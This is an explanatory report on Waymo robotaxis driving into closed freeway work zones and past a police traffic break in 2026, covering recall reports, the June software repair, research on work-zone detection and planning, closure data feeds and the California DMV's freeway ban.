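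On X, Slade wrote that the car sped through construction trucks and swerved around some of them. He was more tentative with KPIX, saying the car was heading into "what we thought were like trucks". Waymo did not mention equipment in the cars' path in its recall report. Slade told Johns that someone on the road "might have got hit", which describes a risk rather than a near miss with a particular worker. In his quoted statements, he does not say how close the car came to anyone on foot.

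A road worker would be a better witness on that point, and could also say whether all the cones were standing when the car arrived. In Phoenix, a worker's statement or a photograph could show whether a barricade blocked any of the ramps.

Waymo did not mention police when it described the May entries. Slade said that police were in the distance before the car accelerated, and that a highway patrol car then chased it with an officer shouting "Stop Waymo". He wrote that the sirens are audible on his video. If he is right, officers saw at least one of the seven entries, and their log or dashboard camera could show the exact place, time and speed.

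Slade's account does not show that the car's software had detected the police, although BroBible's headline describes the car as fleeing them. The car left the freeway and stopped, possibly in response to the siren, instructions from Waymo's staff or its own software's assessment that something was wrong.

Slade said "no one was picking up" at Waymo during the drive. A representative came on the line to check on the couple only after the car had stopped, and Waymo later offered them three free rides worth up to $40 each. Miami Herald's *Waymo Freeway Robotaxis Paused After Rider Says Trip Turned Terrifying* says a remote operator reportedly intervened. Both could be true, because remote assistance staff can send a car a new route without speaking to its passengers. The newspaper may also have been describing the call after the stop. Slade's account is better evidence of what the passengers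 experienced, and by that account they could not reach anyone during the most dangerous part of the ride.

Slade filmed his own ride in May, but his video has since been confused with the November incident near Burlingame, when three Waymo cars entered a closure. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, wrote that the construction-zone video apparently involved three Waymo cars in Burlingame.

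### The traffic break on Interstate 280

On Friday 6 November, CHP officers held back traffic on northbound Interstate 280 to clear debris. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that a driverless Waymo came up to the patrol cars near John Daly Boulevard, at San Francisco's southern edge, and looked for a way past. Someone in the first row of traffic filmed it, and the video had more than 3.3 million views by 17 November. The DMV later cited the incident when it explained the freeway ban.

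Accounts of the footage disagree about how fast the car was going. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) describes the car speeding past other traffic, coming dangerously close to a patrol car and switching on its turn signal. Barmann, whose article links to the same clip, describes two patrol cars swerving between lanes and the Waymo trying to pass them in the fast lane when an officer swerved. In Potter's account, the car edged towards an opening and hesitated, and a patrol car swerved into the gap before the Waymo could pass.

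The three accounts may describe different moments of one encounter, since a traffic break can begin at close to freeway speed and end with everyone stopped. None of them includes a speed. In all three, the car tried to pass and officers physically blocked it.

According to some accounts, the car drove onto the shoulder to get around the police. Maxwell, Barmann and Potter do not mention this, and neither does Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The car may have strayed onto the shoulder beside the fast lane, but this is less certain than the other details.

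An earlier incident on the same freeway did involve the shoulder. In August 2025, a grass fire closed I-280 near Woodside, and officers escorted stranded drivers back to an exit against the normal direction of traffic. A CHP officer had to take over driving a stranded Waymo, according to The Almanac, which published a picture of the car reversing on the shoulder.

### What the police and Waymo said

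The CHP told NBC Bay Area that several officers had manoeuvred their patrol cars to keep the Waymo from passing, according to Potter. The agency emphasised that the car finally stayed behind the traffic break. It also said it had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident.

State rules that took effect on 1 July require companies to keep an emergency line on which first responders can reach a remote operator within 30 seconds, as Maxwell explains. But a car travelling at 65 mph covers more than half a mile in that time, so an officer who sees a robotaxi about to pass a traffic break has good reason to block it before calling.

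The same rules allow officers to send a company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. The company must report the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer asks for a priority review. Potter wrote that no citation had been reported for the I-280 incident. A notice would be useful evidence because it would come from an officer rather than the company or a social media video.

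Waymo told the Associated Press that the "construction zone encounters on U.S. 101" had caused no injuries or collisions. The statement did not cover I-280, although none of the descriptions of the video mentions a collision. Potter later reported that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The viral video is not enough to judge that claim, because it shows one car and none of the traffic breaks that Waymo's cars may have handled correctly.

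### The date, and what it means for Burlingame

The DMV dated the traffic break to 6 November, according to the Associated Press. Potter gave the same date in an article that does not mention the ban, so Potter probably got it from the police or local coverage rather than the DMV's explanation. Maxwell dated the incident to Tuesday 10 November, but that was the day ABC7 shared the video. Barmann, who wrote that the incident happened "early last week", probably made the same mistake.

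5 November is the more likely date for the Burlingame incident, since the DMV and Rivers both put it one day before the traffic break. The three entries Waymo dated to 9 November then look like a second incident, unless the recall report or the press accounts of it have the wrong date.

If Waymo counted all three Burlingame cars among its eight earlier autumn entries, the year's total stays at 24, but the number known to be in work zones rises from 16 to 19.

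### Why passing a traffic break is a different failure

On I-280 there were no cones, signs or published closure. Drivers had to understand from the patrol cars' weaving alone that they should stay behind them, even where the lane ahead looked clear.

Software that treats a weaving patrol car as an ordinary slow vehicle may signal, change lanes and overtake. The Waymo's turn signal is consistent with that, though the video can't show how the software had classified the police car. Barmann asked whether Waymos recognise police only when the police lights are flashing, which implies that the lights were off in the clip. If so, the software had one less cue. Neither better cone detection nor a list of planned closures would have helped.

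The danger can still be similar, because officers may be holding traffic back from people on the road ahead. If a crew is setting out a lane closure there, a car that passes the officers could reach the workers before the cones are in place.

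## Why the cars drove in: the causes Waymo named and the June repair

Waymo named two causes for the work-zone entries in spring 2026: its software failed to recognise the work zone, or it put avoiding other freeway hazards ahead of staying out of the zone. Waymo mentioned only the recognition failure for the six Phoenix entries. For the seven Bay Area entries, it gave both causes, joined by "and/or", and did not say how many cars each applied to.

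Neither cause explains much. Software can miss a work zone because its training data contained too few similar ones, because a truck blocked the sensors' view, or for many other reasons, and Waymo did not say which applied. The May freeway restriction was to last until the company had found the root causes. Waymo began letting the cars back onto freeways on 25 June, so it presumably believed it had found them, but it did not include them when it amended its recall report a week later.

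### Failing to recognise a work zone

A car can fail to recognise a closure in several ways. Its sensors may pick up a sign or cone too late. The software may detect every cone but treat them as separate obstacles rather than as a lane closure. It may also apply a closure to the wrong lane, especially at ramps, where a sign about the exit can stand beside a through lane. Waymo wrote that the Phoenix cars did not recognise the ramp closure signs. That could mean the software never detected the signs, or detected them but did not connect them with the car's route.

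Driving software usually works with probabilities. A warning sign half a mile ahead might slightly raise the estimated probability that a lane is closed, and an arrow board and a row of cones would raise it further. So the evidence is strongest when the car has the least time to act. If the software changes course only when the probability is close to 100%, the car may reach the cones first.

Waymo's flood recall of May 2026 shows that a car can detect a hazard and still do too little to avoid it. Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that was potentially impassable.

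### Putting another hazard first

Once the software has estimated what is around the car, it has to choose a path. A common method is to give each possible path a penalty score, which is higher if the path risks a collision, breaks a traffic rule or requires hard braking. The software then picks the path with the lowest score. If the penalties are badly balanced, the car will avoid a small danger by driving into a larger one.

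Waymo did not name the "other freeway hazards" its cars were avoiding in May. They could have been debris, a truck drifting over its lane line or a vehicle cutting in. Elliot Slade said his car tried to merge and could not, so in his case the hazard may have been the traffic in the next lane.

The numbers in this example are invented, since Waymo has not published its own. A car is driving beside a row of cones when it meets a hazard in its lane. Staying in the lane, close to the hazard, carries a penalty of 8. Entering a closed lane carries a penalty of 20, and the car estimates a probability of 0.3 that the lane behind the cones is closed. The expected penalty for crossing the cones is therefore 0.3 times 20, or 6, which is less than 8, so the car crosses.

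| Invented case | Probability that the lane is closed | Penalty | Cost of crossing | Cost of staying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any repair | 0.3 | 20 | 6 | 8 | crosses |
| Better recognition | 0.6 | 20 | 12 | 8 | stays out |
| Higher penalty | 0.3 | 40 | 12 | 8 | stays out |
| Higher penalty, but the software barely recognises the closure | 0.1 | 40 | 4 | 8 | crosses |
| Better recognition and higher penalty, but a severe hazard | 0.6 | 40 | 24 | 30 | crosses |

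Before the repair, engineers could attribute a car's entry into a work zone to either too low a probability or too small a penalty, because correcting either one would have kept the car out. This may be why Waymo wrote "and/or".

With a penalty of 20, the car stays out only if the estimated probability of a closure is above 0.4. Doubling the penalty lowers that threshold to 0.2, but the car would still enter a closure that the software barely recognises. A severe enough hazard can also make the car cross cones that the software has recognised. That is sometimes the right choice, because a careful human driver might cross cones to avoid a crash.

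Engineers can't simply set the penalty very high. The car might then brake hard or swerve in an open lane, with fast traffic behind it, because of a few cones left on the shoulder. Real driving software also compares many more than two paths, and parts of it may be neural networks with no single penalty to raise.

The defect also included how the cars behaved after they entered. In its letter about the June recall, NHTSA (2026) said the software may let a car enter a closed construction zone and continue driving there. Claims Journal reported that Waymo described the November defect in similar terms. If the software has not detected the closure, it will treat the closed lane as an empty one and may drive at full freeway speed. If it has detected the closure, the car must still merge back into fast traffic to leave, and software that penalises that merge heavily may keep the car where it is.

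### What Waymo changed in June

Waymo first described the repair in one sentence, as better software for avoiding and detecting construction zones plus "additional operational protocols". It detailed the repair's six parts in the amended report of 2 July, which NHTSA published. Waymo did not match these parts to particular entries, so the last column of the table is an inference.

| Part of the repair | Type | Failure it would address |
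|---|---|---|
| Better recognition of freeway construction zones | software | cars in both regions that did not recognise the work zone |
| Higher priority for construction zones over other freeway hazards | software | Bay Area cars that crossed the cones to avoid something else |
| Lower speed when the car may be in a construction zone | software | driving "at speed" through the closure |
| Better response to emergency vehicles when the car may be in a construction zone | software | a car that drives on with police behind it, as Slade described |
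| Better identification of pre-planned construction zones, and steps to keep cars out | operations | the six ramp entries in Phoenix |
| More remote assistance for a car that has entered a construction zone | operations | cars that continue driving inside the closure |

All four software changes, including the higher priority for construction zones, depend on the car detecting the zone. Waymo wrote that the lower speed and the improved response to emergency vehicles apply when the car "detects that it may be in a construction zone". The word "may" suggests that the software does not have to be certain, which would help in doubtful cases, but a car that missed the closure altogether would drive on as before.

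Slowing down would make entering a work zone less dangerous, because the car could stop in a shorter distance, but it would not prevent the entry. Waymo did not say how much its cars would slow or that they would stop, although slowing without stopping was the defect in its flood recall a month earlier. Stopping on a freeway is also risky, because a car that wrongly identified a closure would be standing in a live lane.

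The change for emergency vehicles applies only where the car detects a possible construction zone. It would probably not have helped at the traffic break on Interstate 280, since no work zone is known to have been nearby.

Better handling of pre-planned closures is the only part of the repair that can keep a car away from a closure before its sensors detect anything. Waymo had tried this once before, with the measures that followed the Phoenix entries. Neither set of measures can work if the highway agency's notice is wrong or late, or if Waymo's system misses it.

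More remote assistance helps only after a car has entered a work zone, and only if the car or a person notices. Waymo did not say whether its remote staff gained new powers, such as ordering a car to stop, or whether there were just more of them.

Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June, began returning cars to freeways on 25 June and had updated every vehicle capable of driverless operation by 29 June. It reopened freeways up to four days before the update was complete, though it may have sent only updated cars onto them. The original form that NHTSA published is dated 17 June, but in it Waymo wrote that it "will apply the remedy", even though installation had begun the day before. This wording supports the idea that Waymo wrote the text by 12 June, the earlier of the two filing dates on record.

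Waymo did not describe any tests of the repair in either version of the report. Judging what happened next depends heavily on whether engineers replayed the thirteen entries in simulation or drove the new software past real closures with a human at the wheel.

### Why cars entered closed lanes again

Waymo reported eleven more entries in the autumn and has not publicly explained why they happened after the repair. The closest it came was a spokesperson's statement, quoted by Wilkins, that the November recalls were standard steps "as we scale to more complex driving environments". That suggests the cars were facing harder situations, but it does not identify what went wrong in any of the entries.

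If some of the autumn cars drove into lanes that police had closed after a crash, the June repair may never have covered those situations, because it was for construction zones. A crash closure, with fire engines, flares and a few hastily placed cones, looks unlike a planned closure with a mile of signs. Waymo said the defect arose in "unusual circumstances", which fits this explanation, though a company might use that phrase for almost any rare failure.

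This explanation could account for some or all of the eight entries between 1 October and 6 November, whose circumstances are unknown. It cannot account for the three on 9 November, or the Burlingame incident if that was separate, because those cars entered the kind of closure the repair was meant to handle.

If Waymo's cars drove more freeway miles in the autumn than in the spring, the number of work-zone entries could have stayed the same even though each mile had become safer. Waymo recorded thirteen entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and eleven in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The November recall covered 16% more vehicles than the June one, so if entries had risen in proportion to the number of vehicles and days, there would have been about sixteen in the autumn.

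That comparison is too rough to show that the repair worked. The spring entries were so clustered that one more or one fewer bad day would have changed the result. A useful comparison would need the number of closures the cars passed in each period, or at least the freeway miles they drove. Press accounts of the November recall include neither.

Extra driving also cannot be a full explanation. It gives a weakness more chances to appear, but the weakness still has to be there.

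**An incomplete repair** is the simplest explanation for the three entries on 9 November. Cars had again driven into coned-off construction lanes, as in May, more than four months after Waymo finished installing the repair. Recognition is again part of the problem in the description of the November defect that Wilkins quotes. The words "failing to avoid" might refer to the ranking of hazards or just describe the result.

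The invented example shows how an improvement could still leave this gap. A repair may raise the estimated probability from 0.3 to 0.6 at one closure but only from 0.05 to 0.1 at another, where the cones are further apart or a truck hides the arrow board. Engineers who tested mainly on closures like those of April and May could have missed the second kind.

The June recall covered only the fifth-generation system. Waymo wrote that all vehicles capable of driverless operation received the repair, but did not say whether that included sixth-generation cars. Still, unrepaired sixth-generation cars cannot explain all the autumn entries if the first eight involved both generations, as Wilkins's account suggests.

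Waymo described the November defect as involving freeway lanes, and none of the autumn entries is known to have happened at a closed ramp. The better handling of pre-planned closures may therefore have prevented a repeat of the Phoenix failures. But if the lane closures that the cars entered in November were also planned and published, it failed there.

Waymo updates its cars' software regularly, and a later release could have weakened the June repair or interacted badly with it. This would fit the summer gap in the listed entries, but so would the limited freeway service at the time. Press accounts of the November recall do not link the defect to a particular release.

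It is also unclear whether the three cars that entered closed lanes on 9 November had received the update of 6 November. Waymo usually installs software in stages, and the June repair took thirteen days to reach the whole fleet. If Waymo only began installing the November update on the 6th, the three cars may not have had it by the 9th. If the change was instead part of the hand-signal update that Waymo completed on the 6th, all the cars already had it.

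The three entries on 9 November most plausibly happened because the June repair was incomplete or because a later change undid part of it. Waymo could check by running the June and November software on the sensor recordings from those cars. If the June version also crosses the cones, the repair was incomplete from the start, but if only the November version does, a later change caused the entries. For the other eight entries, a different kind of closure is an equally plausible explanation.

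### The school-bus repair

A software release had already caused a problem of this kind in the autumn of 2025, when Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for school buses with flashing red lights and then drove on too early. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), with far more detail than it later gave for the freeway entries.

The software included a feature meant to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature did no known harm at school-bus stops until a release on 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting behind a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus, and would then move off to clear the way.

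The cars had responded to the school bus, but their software ranked getting out of the bus's way above staying still. In May 2026 the freeway software likewise put a lesser concern first, at least in the work-zone entries to which that cause applied. In the school-bus case, a later release also exposed a fault in a feature that had seemed harmless.

Waymo decided on a software fix on 30 October 2025 and installed it between 5 and 17 November. Texas authorities had asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but when it announced the recall in December, it said the fixes were sufficient and it would not do so, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

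NHTSA is now examining whether that repair failed. The agency opened its first investigation on 17 October 2025 after media reports, according to its *ODI Resume* (2025). On 6 November 2026, it replaced that investigation with a recall query, which checks whether a recall has fixed the defect. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

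Most of the incidents could have come after the repair even if it had halved their rate, because the period after it was much longer. Waymo dated the first known incident to 22 September 2025, eight weeks before it finished the repair, whereas almost a year passed between the repair and the query. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate before and after.

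Waymo told reporters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Citations are a poor measure of how often the cars fail, because a violation leads to one only if someone records it and an authority acts on it. The first incident Waymo identified, in which a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed the bus, did not lead to a citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring.

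A recall query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the repair failed. This query concerns only school buses. Waymo itself filed a second recall, for the freeways, thirteen days after NHTSA opened the query.

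## What tests show about automated vehicles in work zones

Waymo blamed the spring entries on poor recognition of work zones, poor ranking of hazards, or both. In researchers' tests of similar problems, other driving software often missed the signs and objects that mark a work zone. Even software that had the location of every cone often picked the wrong lane.

### Recognising the work zone

Many of these experiments use ROADWork, a collection of 7,416 images from 18 American cities that Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published in 2024 (*ROADWork Dataset*). The team took about a third of the images in Pittsburgh with a phone mounted in a car and picked the rest from road-inspection videos. They outlined 15 types of object, including cones, barriers, workers and arrow boards, and transcribed the signs. They also described each scene in words and used the videos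 to reconstruct the driver's path.

The team tested software on four tasks: detecting objects, reading signs, describing the scene and predicting a drivable path. They scored detection by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises missed objects, false alarms and inaccurate outlines. Two general-purpose vision models not specially trained on work zones scored 2.9 and 4.2. A standard detection model trained on ROADWork scored about 30, or 48 under a looser standard for outlines. *WorkIng* (Xie, Rößle and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 43 on the stricter measure, using a newer model and added simulated images.

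The low scores before training are weak evidence about Waymo, which has far more driving data than a university. But work zones are rare in ordinary driving data. Ghosh and colleagues found them in only about 0.4% of the images in BDD100K, a large public driving dataset. Cities also use different barricades and markers. The team trained a model on one city and applied a technique meant to adapt it to new places. In other cities, it still scored 14 points lower on barricades and 21 points lower on vertical panels (upright striped markers) than a model trained on all the cities.

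Small signs caused the sharpest drop in performance. A text-reading model got 56% of words right across all the work-zone signs, but only 13% on signs smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. Cropping and enlarging the small signs raised that to about 35%. A four-foot diamond-shaped warning sign would appear 32 pixels across at roughly 110 metres, assuming the camera dimensions that *SAGE* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses for these images. A car at 65 mph covers that distance in less than four seconds. Waymo's cameras may well resolve signs from further away, but with any camera, words become too small to read at some distance.

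Night driving is harder to assess because nearly all the ROADWork images show daylight. About 88% of the scenes in nuScenes, another widely used dataset, are also in daylight, according to *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026).

Xie and colleagues recorded a German motorway work zone by day and by night with six cameras and a lidar. They trained separate detection models for each condition and scored them out of 100.

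| Detection model | Training data | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | this work zone | 79 | 82 |
| Cameras only | this work zone | 44 | 44 |
| Lidar only | ordinary driving | 56 | 49 |
| Cameras only | ordinary driving | 22 | 15 |

Lidar works well in the dark because it supplies its own light. The day and night scores are not strictly comparable because the night test left out some rare types of object. But the gap between lidar and cameras is large in both conditions, and so is the drop in scores from training only on ordinary roads.

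Darkness had a clearer effect on path planning. One planning model's average error rose from 0.62 metres by day to 0.94 metres at night, and another's rose from 0.74 to 0.90 metres. The team had recorded less driving at night, so the planners may have done worse partly because they had less night driving to train on.

Waymo's cars carry lidar, so the camera-only scores are a poor guide to their performance. The lidar scores may overstate it, because large, solid barriers lined much of the German work zone, and cones are smaller. Lidar is also much less useful than a camera for reading the words on a ramp closure sign.

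Researchers can simulate the night scenes they lack. *WZPlanner* (2026) uses 154,656 examples covering day, dusk and night in three levels of rain, but 97% of them are synthetic. Xie and colleagues found that adding simulated work zones to real recordings improved their models. Detection models trained on simulation alone scored 30 at best in the real work zone.

### Choosing the right lane

In *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) tested planning separately from recognition. They turned dashcam videos of work zones into 2,201 simulated scenes and gave five planning programs the exact position of every object and vehicle. They kept only scenes in which the human driver's path scored above 90 out of 100.

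The best program, which combined a planner trained on driving data with hand-written safety rules, scored 57.5. A program that used only rules scored 53, and the three that relied on learning alone scored between 18 and 33. All five were developed for ordinary traffic and often failed to make the lane changes the work zone required.

The layout caused more difficulty than other traffic did. When the team removed all the moving vehicles and people, the best program's score rose only to 62. The best program left the mapped lanes in only 1.2% of scenes, but in 17.8% it drove outside the lanes the human driver had used. Some of the lanes it used instead may have been open, so 17.8% may overstate how often it entered a closure.

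The map may contribute to these errors. Some planners use the centre line of each mapped lane as a guide, which helps on a normal road but steers the car the wrong way when cones lead traffic out of its lane. The map in these tests did not show temporary closures.

Painted lines can mislead software in the same way. In *WorkDrive*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models, which process images and text. The models could detect cones and barriers, but they relied on familiar features such as lane markings and failed to use what they detected to plan correctly. Training that linked the cones and barriers to the driving decision reduced the average path error by 9%.

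Failure rates for such models depend heavily on the test. *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* (Liao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on ROADWork scenes. A path counted as wrong if it strayed from the human driver's by more than 50 pixels on average and more than 100 at the end. The models failed most of their attempts in 70% to 82% of the scenarios. They included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, which are now well behind the best available. Liu and colleagues later tested a model from one of the same families without training it on work zones. They gave it the first stretch of the human's path, and its average error was only 26 pixels.

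*OpenLongTail* (2026) reports that two versions of the driving model Alpamayo collided in 50% of simulated work-zone events. That figure probably comes from very few cases, because the collision rates for the other types of event include 33.3%, 71.4% and 75%, which look like fractions of single-digit totals.

The *SAGE* experiments separate understanding a work zone from steering through it. Liu and colleagues' program generated 120 possible paths for each of 2,306 scenes. In 87% of scenes, at least one path was within an average of 10 pixels of the human's path, but the program often chose a different one. Choosing poorly among the paths accounted for 53% of its total error.

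The team then added a vision-language model to help choose a path. The model was right 93% of the time when it named the side of the road with the work zone, but about 2% of the paths it drew ended on that side when the human driver's did not. The combined system used the model's path only as advice for choosing among the 120 paths, and it checked the choice against rules based on the federal manual of signs and markings.

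With this help, the share of paths that hit an object, entered the work space or crossed a line of cones fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. It fell from 34% to 24% in the 137 scenes where continuing as before would have caused such an error. Those scenes are the closest match to the situation of a car whose lane is about to close.

These experiments show that planning can fail even when recognition succeeds, but they do not reproduce the second cause Waymo described, avoiding "other freeway hazards". No car in them had to avoid debris or a swerving truck while beside a row of cones.

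### Time to react at freeway speed

At 65 mph, a car travels about 29 metres a second. If it first recognises a closure 100 metres before the cones, it has just under 3.5 seconds to decide and change lanes.

Stopping is not much easier. A car that brakes immediately at an ordinary rate of 3.4 metres per second squared needs about 124 metres to stop from that speed. An emergency stop on a dry road takes roughly 60 metres, but it leaves the car stationary in front of fast traffic.

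Computing time uses up part of the 3.5 seconds. The vision-language model in the *SAGE* system took about 0.7 seconds to report where the work zone was and about three seconds to finish its path, during which a car at 65 mph would travel 87 metres. The system's faster geometric program can choose a path without waiting for the model, but it then has to do so without the model's advice. Liao and colleagues cut their system's planning time to 0.58 seconds, or 17 metres of travel at that speed, by retrieving solutions prepared from earlier failures.

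Some companies say their vehicles can detect work zones from much further away. Aurora's *Navigating through a construction zone* describes the company's driverless truck system detecting one from more than 400 metres away, which would give it almost 14 seconds at 65 mph. But Aurora chose the example for a promotional video, and one success does not show how far the system can detect a work zone at night in poor conditions.

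The short distances matter when a car has missed the advance warning signs or a truck hides the cones. A car following two seconds behind a truck may not see the closed lane clearly until the truck moves over, with about 58 metres left. Xie and colleagues included a vehicle blocking the view in half of their simulated scenarios.

### What Waymo has published

In *WOD-E2E*, Waymo researchers (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) released 4,021 short recordings from the company's driving logs so that outside researchers could test their models on rare and difficult driving. Construction is one of the 11 categories, and it includes closures that force a change of route, people in uniform directing traffic and damaged road surfaces.

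The team searched 6.4 million miles of logs to show how rare these situations are. Automatic filters selected 0.1% of the miles, and human reviewers kept less than a third of those, leaving about 0.03% for all 11 categories together. The rate for construction alone must be lower. Waymo's cars could still pass roadworks often, because the filters were designed to find difficult cases, and a car that passes an ordinary lane closure without trouble may not count as one.

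The dataset shows that Waymo was collecting difficult construction scenes by October 2025, six months before the first known entry in Phoenix. It does not show how well the taxis handled them. The model Waymo supplied for comparison is heavily simplified, uses only cameras, and was not trained on the company's internal driving data.

In an earlier post, Waymo (2023) said its cars responded to handheld signs, steered around cones of all colours and sizes, and changed lanes for roadworks even without proper signs. The post described driving in large, dense cities, two years before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public. It supports the idea that the cars could handle many work zones, but not that they could do so reliably at 65 mph.

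None of the experiments described here tested the software in Waymo's taxis. Liu and colleagues cite the June recall as an example of the problem they study, but they tested their own system. Waymo's taxis may fail less often than the research models or in different ways. The experiments make a recognition failure plausible and give a reason to suspect the planning software as well, but they cannot establish which fault sent any particular car into a closed lane.

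### Telling the car in advance

A road agency can also publish its closures as data that cars can read. The US Department of Transportation developed a common format for this, the Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx), which it describes as a way to get work-zone data into vehicles for human drivers and automated systems. In January 2021 the department awarded about $2.4 million to 13 projects in 13 states to produce these feeds. Version 4.0 of WZDx added separate feeds for lane closures and for the traffic-control devices on site, according to AASHTO Journal's *USDOT Upgrades Work Zone Data Exchange*.

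California already has much of the underlying information. According to FHWA's *Work Zone Mobility and Safety Program*, Caltrans records all work on state highways in its Lane Closure System, and a traffic-monitoring system that uses those records updates every five minutes. A car at 65 mph travels more than five miles between updates. Caltrans' *Terms and Definitions for the Lane Closure System Web Report* lists separate statuses for closures that are planned, in progress, completed or cancelled. A fleet operator could therefore tell whether a planned closure is actually in place, provided that someone reports status changes promptly.

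The Lane Closure System does not contain a detailed map of each lane, so California PATH, a transport research programme at the University of California, Berkeley, had to build a mapping tool when it converted the system's records into a WZDx feed. The missing detail matters for closed lanes like those in the Bay Area, but very little for closed ramps like those in Phoenix.

Work zone data can go wrong at several points on the way to the car. In the process Caltrans described in November 2025, someone registers the location of the work, someone else may update its status from a phone at the site, a separate system publishes the data, and a navigation app, radio service or roadside transmitter delivers it. A late or mistaken entry at the start will pass through every later step.

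Connected equipment can reduce reliance on manual updates. A connected arrow board transmits its position and whether it is switched on. Colorado adds these signals to a feed of mostly planned events entered by traffic-centre staff, according to ITE's *Connected Work Zone Verification and Validation Survey Results*, a December 2025 survey of agencies and suppliers. State officials reported that the boards give more accurate locations and keep a closure listed when work overruns. Their survey answer gives no error rate from before or after the change.

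The National Academies' *Data Integration, Sharing, and Management for Transportation Planning and Traffic Operations* (2025) likewise concludes that combining data from smart devices with planned closure data improves accuracy. But there seems to be no published trial of how often Caltrans' feed misses a closure, puts it in the wrong place or reports it late. Researchers could test this fairly easily by comparing the feed with the times and positions recorded by connected arrow boards.

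Other agencies are still improving their data. In Virginia, staff have to enter each closure in two separate systems, and the databases that receive the information display it differently. A state project to improve this is due to finish in February 2028, according to VTRC's *Improving the Quality and Useability of Planned and Active Work Zone Data*.

A taxi operator can benefit from an imperfect feed of road closures. A closure listed by mistake sends the car on a slower route, but the car may drive up to an unlisted closure at full speed. An operator could therefore avoid every stretch with a planned closure, even before a crew confirms that work has begun, and accept some unnecessary detours. That would not help when police close a lane after a crash.

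## The California DMV's finding of an imminent hazard

On 11 November 2026, the California DMV restricted Waymo's deployment permit, under which the company carries paying passengers, and its permit for testing cars with nobody at the wheel. Waymo may no longer operate or test driverless cars on any freeway in the state, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Its taxis can still carry passengers on surface streets. Some trips will take longer, especially around Los Angeles, where the service area now includes Long Beach, Santa Clarita, Anaheim and Irvine.

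The DMV does not appear to have published the order or the amended permits. Its public explanation consists of an emailed statement and comments from its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman.

The DMV's statement covers only driverless vehicles, but some reports made the ban sound slightly broader. KQED, for example, wrote that Waymo could not operate or test its autonomous vehicles on freeways. Companies test cars with a human driver under a separate permit, which the statement does not mention. Waymo can presumably still run cars on California freeways with a specialist at the wheel, though state rules bar it from charging passengers in a test car.

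The DMV could have chosen a narrower restriction under its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, such as a smaller fleet, shorter hours, a smaller area or a person in each car. It did not explain why it banned the cars from every freeway in the state when both November incidents it cited happened in the Bay Area. One good reason would be that the cars share driving software, so a fault that appears near San Francisco could also appear in Los Angeles.

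The DMV could also have imposed much broader restrictions. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, lost both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to a California Assembly document. Waymo kept both permits, but they no longer cover freeways.

### The DMV's reasons

The DMV concluded that Waymo's driverless freeway operations were an imminent hazard because of "recurring incursions" into zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present". It cited 18 May, when Waymo's cars drove into Bay Area work zones. After restrictions and corrective actions, three more cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame in November.

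Groveman told KQED that the Interstate 280 incident, in which a Waymo tried to pass a police traffic break, also contributed to the order. But the finding mentions only construction zones, so the I-280 incident seems to have been supporting evidence that the cars mishandled another unusual freeway situation.

It is unclear who imposed the "prior restrictions" that Groveman mentioned. Waymo described its May restriction as voluntary, and the DMV has not said that it issued an order at that time. If the DMV relied on Waymo's restriction, then Waymo also decided when its cars were ready to return, a decision that the November order gives to the DMV.

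The DMV's public case rests on the ten known work-zone entries in California. The DMV did not cite the six in Phoenix, although it should have known about them, because manufacturers must send it a copy of any federal defect report on the day they file it, and Waymo's June report included the Phoenix entries.

The DMV may also have known about the eight other autumn entries before Waymo reported them in its November recall. When it suspects an imminent hazard, it can require a company to respond quickly with information, including a list of all similar incidents with times, coordinates and software versions. The DMV has not said whether it did so here. If any of the eight entries were in California work zones, the DMV's case is stronger than its public statement suggests.

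### The legal test

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines an imminent hazard for both permits. The definition requires an operating condition that presents "a substantial likelihood that a severe injury" may occur or worsen unless the DMV restricts or stops operations before it can finish investigating the risk.

The DMV can act before a crash or an injury occurs. The period that counts as "imminent" is however long an investigation would take, not just a few hours. The definition puts no number on "substantial likelihood", and the word "may" weakens the test further. The DMV therefore has a lot of room for judgement, but it still has to connect the hazard to severe injury, so breaking a traffic rule would not be enough on its own.

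The rules for the two permits differ in several ways.

| | Deployment permit | Driverless testing permit |
|---|---|---|
| Sections that allow an immediate restriction | 228.22(c) and 228.24(b)(9) | 227.46(c) and 227.48(c) |
| What follows a finding of imminent hazard | the DMV may act at once | under 227.48(c), the DMV must act at once |
| Usual notice without such a finding | 30 days | 15 days for a suspension or revocation |
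| Time to request a hearing | 5 days for an immediate restriction | 60 days |

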